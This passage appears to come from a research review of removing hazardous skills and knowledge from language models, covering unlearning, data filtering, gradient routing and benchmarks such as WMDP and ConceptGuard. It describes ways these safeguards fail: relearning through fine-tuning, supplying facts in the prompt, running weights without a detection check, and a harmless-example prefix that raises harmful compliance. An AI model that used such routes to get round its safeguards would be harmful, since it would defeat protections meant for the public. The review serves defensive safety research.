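$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

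Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4 on code, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 on math, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An activation of 5 is one standard deviation above the code average, so the method replaces it with 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the math average.

Neuron Adjust handles each neuron separately, while the second technique, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of a whole layer at once. It records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on prompts that use the unwanted skill, then sets a range of $\alpha$ standard deviations either side of each mean. If a new prompt's activations all fall within these ranges, the system stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

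In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of between about 15 and 20 standard deviations contained all the math prompts and none of the code prompts. When the researchers applied the technique to both skills in Llama-3-70B, the results were striking:

| | Math (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| With both skills blocked | 8.1% | 0.5% | 64.8% |

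(In the main experiments, they ran each method three times and reported the best result.)

Li and colleagues also tried Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning method. It removed math while keeping code, but when they used it to remove code and keep math, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that both skills share. Shared neurons may not be the whole explanation, because Kum and colleagues protected the weights that matter for general text and removed Python from three models without making them incoherent. Training can also disable programming. *Reveal and Release* (2025), which used math as the skill to keep because it overlaps with code, reports a score of zero on a stricter version of the programming benchmark MBPP.

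The activation patterns somewhat support the claim that skills leave large traces. In most layers, the average activations for math and code were roughly perpendicular, so the difference involves the layer's overall pattern. The box is weaker evidence, because a single out-of-range neuron among thousands is enough to put a prompt outside it.

Both results could also reflect the format of the prompts, because activations at the end of a word problem may differ from those at the end of a programming exercise before the model has done any math or programming. MMLU has sections on mathematics, yet the score hardly changed, which suggests that the system was recognizing prompts like those in GSM8K more than mathematics in general. Li and colleagues suggest that private data might occupy smaller regions than skills, but they didn't test this, so there is no figure for a single fact to compare with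 those for skills.

A model that abstains on recognized prompts still has the skill. Its weights are unchanged, so anyone who has them can restore the skill by running the model without the check, with no training needed. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, Key Space Detection could still filter prompts using little compute, but it would have to recognize the skill in forms that its example prompts didn't include.

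### Comparing with models that never had the skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, provide the comparison needed for the relearning ratio. They trained small models on records of chess games and studied one skill, responding to check, which means making a move that ends the threat to the king. Some models were never trained to predict these replies. Others learned the skill, then lost it after the researchers either stopped training them on it or applied an unlearning method.

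Starting from equal performance, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to learn it as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. The relearning ratio was between 0.05 and 0.2, so most of the skill had survived its apparent removal. For writing the formulas of molecules, the models that had never had the skill needed 4 to 11 times as much training. For making verbs agree with their subjects, they needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as much, but there the removal hadn't reduced performance to the level of a model that never had the skill.

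One unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains a model to make the right answers less probable. Chess models trained this way to unlearn replying to check regained much of the skill within 12 steps of ordinary training, although none of those steps trained them on such replies. The models that had never had the skill barely changed.

However, a model might need little training to relearn a skill that had been completely erased. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check, but had learned much else about chess, needed less than 1% as much training to learn this skill as a new network did. (The figure is 3.1% to 7.5% if we include preparatory steps with no examples of the skill.) When the researchers substituted an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training as they did for the real rule. Much of the reduction in training must therefore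 have come from what they already knew about chess, which fits the view that skills are built from shared parts.

### The same measurements for facts

Unlearning has similar problems with facts, where the equivalent of a new input is a new wording. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) reports that unlearning often fails when the wording changes. After Llama-2-7B had unlearned facts about invented authors, it still gave reworded answers a probability of up to 17.5%, and the first word of the right answer could reappear in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues likewise used classifiers to recover almost every athlete's original sport from some of their edited models. These results don't show whether more remains of facts or of skills after unlearning, because the studies used different models, probes and unlearning methods.

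Relearning is harder to compare between skills and facts. One fact seldom reveals another, so a test of facts can keep the forgotten facts out of the new training data. That does not work for skills, because examples of a skill all teach the same procedure. A test of skills therefore needs a comparison with a model that never had the skill.

Facts often fail that test too, as Guo and colleagues found when they retrained their edited models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that the format of the new text affects relearning more than its topic does. Harmless sentences about the same people in a different format didn't bring the forgotten facts back, but sentences about other people in the same format did. In such cases, unlearning may have suppressed a way of answering and left the fact intact.

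The closest comparison comes from Marosi and Antal's seven-billion-weight models. Two of them had no training on stating the capitals of countries. At the end of their other training, they learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the training a new network needed. Another model saw only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust. It closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the training an ordinary model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The percentages are similar, but those for capitals measure the training needed to reach a fixed score, while the one for Rust measures the training needed to close half a gap. The researchers had also withheld this material from the start, rather than removing something the models had learned. None of these studies removed both a fact and a skill from one model and measured how much training it took to restore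 each.

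## What this means for removing hazardous competence

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network would need competence that we can divide into three layers. The first is rare facts, such as results that appear in only a few specialist papers, or flaws in one version of one program. The second is domain procedures, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed, or whether a bug would let an outsider take control of a computer. The third is general reasoning and coding, which let the model make plans, read documents and write working programs.

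| Layer | Who else uses it | What they would lose if a developer removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | A few specialists, such as vaccine researchers or the engineers who maintain a faulty program | Answers they can usually look up |
| Domain procedures | Most people who work in the field | Help with everyday work |
| General reasoning and coding | Nearly everyone | Most of the model's value |

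Removing rare facts affects legitimate users the least, so a developer would naturally start there. But it prevents harm only if an attacker needs those facts and doesn't have them. If the model can do the damage without them, the developer has to remove something that far more people use.

### Biology and cybersecurity

In biology, specialized knowledge may be the scarce part of hazardous competence. A model can help a student with genetics or summarize a drug trial without storing any facts about dangerous viruses.

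In cybersecurity, attack and defense use many of the same skills, since engineers have to find flaws before they can fix them. Many of the relevant facts are public because software companies announce flaws so that customers will install the repairs. Deleting those facts from a model would do little to stop it if it can discover new flaws. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models had done original security research and compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

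This contrast between the two fields still needs testing, and the evidence for it is indirect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept text about hazardous biology out of a model's training data and saw little effect on its general abilities. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from four finished models. The models' scores on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell substantially only when their scores on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, fell too. But the two studies differed in method as well as subject, and either difference could explain the results.

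In an online discussion of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien called it "plausibly difficult" to filter out offensive cybersecurity knowledge without weakening ordinary software engineering, but added that he had once thought the same about biology. A commenter there argued that writing a working exploit is harder for a language model than finding a flaw and patching it, because an exploit often chains several steps together. If so, attackers might need extra steps that most programmers don't. But security testers also write exploits, to check which flaws are serious.

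A direct test would be to train two models on the same code, include material about attacks for only one of them, and compare how well they write exploits, fix flaws and do ordinary programming.

### Removing the facts and leaving the skills

Sondej and Yang's results suggest that a developer can remove hazardous facts with little disruption to the rest of the model. But anyone who has the facts can get around this by putting them in the prompt.

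O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They used another language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking, which developers apply after the main training, was more successful here. It changes the model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce. Models with this protection often failed to use the abstract even though it contained the answer. But no defense worked when the researchers first trained the model on hazardous biology text and then supplied the abstract.

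An attacker who supplies the facts to the model must already have them, which limits how much the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model's search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool directly. The model could still help someone who has the documents but can't understand or combine them. Removing facts from a model therefore protects more when the facts are hard to get than when they are public but hard to use, as may often be the case in cybersecurity.

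A company that runs a model on its own servers could even use this weakness by giving only vetted researchers access to a database of the sensitive facts.

A capable model might also work out the missing facts. Another commenter in the discussion with O'Brien argued that general science, engineering principles and news stories may together contain enough information for a model to reconstruct hazardous knowledge. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* can't show how serious this problem is for the strongest models, because they used models with 6.9 billion weights that were weaker than other open models of that size.

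### Cutting an unshared part

A developer could also try to disable a dangerous skill by removing an unshared part, much as Orgad and colleagues did for harmful compliance. Technical skills are a harder case, because their legitimate uses may need nearly the same parts. Ronchetti's method tries to protect those uses first and change only what is left:

1. Collect harmless questions that are close to harmful ones. For example, a question about checking that a security repair works might be close to one about attacking an unrepaired system.
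2. Run the harmless questions through the model and record the activation vectors that enter a weight matrix $W$. Find the main directions in which these vectors point, and keep enough of them to account for 95% of the vectors' total squared length. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are those directions.
3. Train the model to get worse at predicting text about attacks, but stop the change in the weights, $\Delta W$, from responding to the protected directions:

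$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^T)$$

If an activation vector $h$ lies entirely in the protected directions, $(I - VV^T)h$ is zero and the edited matrix gives the same output as the original. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and harmless questions use only the first. The projection then turns a harmful question's vector from (3, 1) into (0, 1), so the edit's effect depends only on the second coordinate.

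Ronchetti edited the outputs of attention heads in the last quarter of the layers. In a sample of 100 questions, the protected directions took up an average of only 8% of the available dimensions there. That leaves most of the dimensions free to edit, but the harmful skill could still depend mostly on the protected 8%.

These results are for the version of the method that uses training. The harmful requests come from the ConceptGuard benchmark, and each cell shows the percentage before and after the edit.

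| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

After the edit, Qwen refused most harmful requests and still answered every harmless one, but its WMDP score hardly moved. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly made refusal more likely and didn't erase the facts. This would explain why SmolLM3, which almost never refused requests before the edit, kept answering them afterward. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost 20 points on MMLU.

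Two further tests of Qwen suggest that the edit left the competence in place. When one harmless question and answer came before a harmful request, the edited model's compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8%. In the relearning test, 100 steps of training on text about attacks didn't raise its WMDP score. This is weak evidence of resistance to relearning, because the edit had lowered the score by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was very little to relearn.

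Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built the benchmark to test whether a model can lose the harmful uses of a subject and keep the harmless ones. It contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, covering 68 subjects such as encryption and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. Another language model scores the answers, and the main measure is

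$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless questions} - \text{harmfulness on harmful ones}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An ideal model would get 1, and a model that never said anything useful or harmful would get 0.

They first trained models on both halves of the benchmark, then tried to remove the harmful half with four unlearning methods. For comparison, they trained one model on the harmless half alone and another on the harmless half plus refusals of the harmful requests.

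| Training | Separation in Qwen2.5-3B | Separation in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then the best unlearning method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The best unlearning method, RMU, achieved only about half the separation of a model that had never trained on the harmful examples. It did better in larger Qwen models, reaching a separation of 0.53 in one with 32 billion weights, but Kale and Harris didn't train a comparison model of that size.

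The easiest subjects to separate varied from model to model. Automation was among the three best subjects for three of the four methods in the small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods in Llama. A developer therefore can't assume a subject that separates well in one model will do so in another.

ConceptGuard leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it mostly covers less severe harms. Its harmfulness score doesn't distinguish refusal from lost ability, because both lower it. The harmful examples came from GPT-3.5 and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a method might partly be separating the two models' writing styles.

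### Keeping the material out of training

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that they don't have to remove the competence later. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a classifier in the final stage to check the flagged documents and keep those it classified as harmless. Filtering brought the models' scores on hazardous biology close to chance.

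They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. This was a larger attack than earlier studies had tried, but it used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The models improved but still did much worse than the unfiltered one. Training on unrelated text from Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

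Filtering lasts longer because it leaves little for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to find and supply the missing training material. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be a real obstacle, since making the WMDP questions and their accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000.

Filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text could make models less resistant to some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering could prevent exploit writing only to the extent that the skill depends on such knowledge.

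Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering training data can remove medicine from a model but keep the neighboring field of biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about a footballer has one paragraph on knee surgery, a document filter must keep or discard the entire article, but a token filter can prevent the model from learning to predict that paragraph and leave the rest.

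With token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, and its answers to common health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions or its other non-medical subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got larger, so they found no sign at these sizes that larger models could make up for the missing text.

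One of the exams uses clinical cases, which require some judgment as well as recall, so filtering may have kept both procedures and facts out of the model. Security is probably harder to filter, because an ordinary program can teach a technique that is also useful in an exploit without containing anything a classifier would flag.

Biology sometimes has clearer boundaries between hazardous and harmless data, since it's much easier to label a genome as viral than a piece of code as useful only for attacks. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

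### Making the competence local during training

A stricter filter lets less hazardous text through but discards more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that only 44% of what the filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged was hazardous biology, and it proposes a form of gradient routing instead. In this training method, the developer keeps the hazardous text in the training data, directs what the model learns from it into a few reserved weights, and deletes those weights afterward. Wybitul and colleagues later used gradient routing to vary how much biology overlapped with other subjects.

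In the main experiment, biology articles from Wikipedia stood in for hazardous text, and the model had 254 million weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. Reserve one attention head and a small share of the MLP neurons in every layer.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: hazardous, harmless and unlabeled. The researchers put the biology articles in the first group, a random tenth of the other articles in the second and the rest in the third.
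3. On hazardous text, let the whole model make its prediction and calculate a gradient for every weight. Then set the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero, so that only the reserved weights change.
4. On harmless text, switch off the reserved weights while the model makes its prediction. This teaches the rest of the model to work without them.
5. On unlabeled text, train the whole model normally.
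6. When training is over, set the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates mislabeled data because the reserved weights start to specialize. Once they have learned from labeled biology articles, unlabeled ones tend to activate them too. The reserved weights then get larger updates from biology than from other text, and absorb much of what the model would otherwise have learned in its other weights.

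The researchers measured this with a model of 64 million weights, which they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish after deliberately leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. Afterward, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

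Leakage would have been 100% with a filter that missed the same text, because the model would have learned from all of that text. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In the biology experiment, the researchers compared gradient routing with two filters, one that removed only biology text and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighboring subjects than the stricter one. On unrelated subjects, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, about the same as ordinary training with 5% less computing power. Relearning biology took as long as after the stricter filter, and seven times as long as after RMU.

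A developer would also get two models from one training run. Trusted users could have the version that still contains the reserved weights.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Biology was 3.7% of the training text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material would be. The researchers expect users could still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

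Removing Spanish may be the more interesting result here, because using a language is closer to a skill than knowing biology is. It requires producing and understanding sentences the model has never seen. But Spanish and English are easy to separate because they have mostly different words, whereas exploits and ordinary programs use the same programming languages. Removing one kind of programming while keeping the others would be a harder test.

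### Choosing the examples to forget

Filtering and gradient routing both require somebody to identify the text that teaches the hazardous skill. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that this may not be possible for general capabilities. They use "untraining" to mean removing the effect of certain examples, and "unlearning" to mean removing the whole behavior that those examples illustrate. If $D$ is the full training data, $S$ is the set of examples a developer has found and $S^{\text{full}}$ is every example of the behavior, the two goals are to match these models:

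$$\text{untraining: } \text{Train}(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{unlearning: } \text{Train}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 descriptions of exploits and a developer finds 1,000 of them. Successful untraining would produce a model that behaved as though it had trained without those 1,000. That model would probably have learned much the same from the other 9,000, so untraining might change almost nothing. Successful unlearning would produce a model that behaved as though it had never seen any of the 10,000.

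But the definition of unlearning works only if $S^{\text{full}}$ exists. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude capabilities such as edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, because they may come from many different examples, with no natural set to remove. Exploit writing could be similar, because a model may learn parts of it from programming manuals, bug reports and ordinary code. A model may still learn the skill if a developer removes only descriptions of exploits, but it may not learn to program if the developer removes everything that contributes to the skill.

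Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection about derived capabilities, which are abilities that a model gains from certain data but can use far beyond it. In their example, a model becomes better at mathematics by training on solutions that its developer had no right to use. After an attempt at unlearning, the model might refuse every question in that dataset and still solve new problems using the methods it learned there. The unlearning would wrongly appear successful in a test that covered only the original questions.

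Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the data. Unlearning in this sense would also remove any ability the model gained only from that data. A method that changes only the model's answers can leave those abilities in place.

But the stricter definition doesn't guarantee safety. If ordinary code is enough to teach exploit writing, a model would have the skill even if it had never seen descriptions of exploits or had perfectly unlearned them. Yoon and colleagues treat preventing a behavior as a separate goal, which depends on policy. With chemical weapons, for example, someone has to decide whether to block only detailed instructions or also the chemistry behind them.

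### What a WMDP score can show

WMDP is a useful test of whether a developer has removed hazardous facts, but even for that purpose its scores need careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50%.

They therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, without displaying the options together. When the researchers optimized changes to the filtered models' activations to produce correct answers, scores rose on the multiple-choice version but not on the version without displayed options. They suspect that the changes helped the models guess among the options without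 giving them any knowledge of biology.

A score near chance on both stricter versions is good evidence that a model can't recall the facts unaided, but much weaker evidence that it can't carry out a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also depend on interpreting images and using tools, which WMDP doesn't test. The gap is probably larger in cybersecurity, where an attacker's model can look up a forgotten fact, try an attack, see what happens and try again.

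A better test of whether a developer had removed hacking skill would put the model in a simulated network, like the one the UK AI Security Institute used, and let it consult reference documents. The developer could repeat the test after further training and in several languages. The developer could also give the model ordinary programming and repair tasks to measure what legitimate users had lost.
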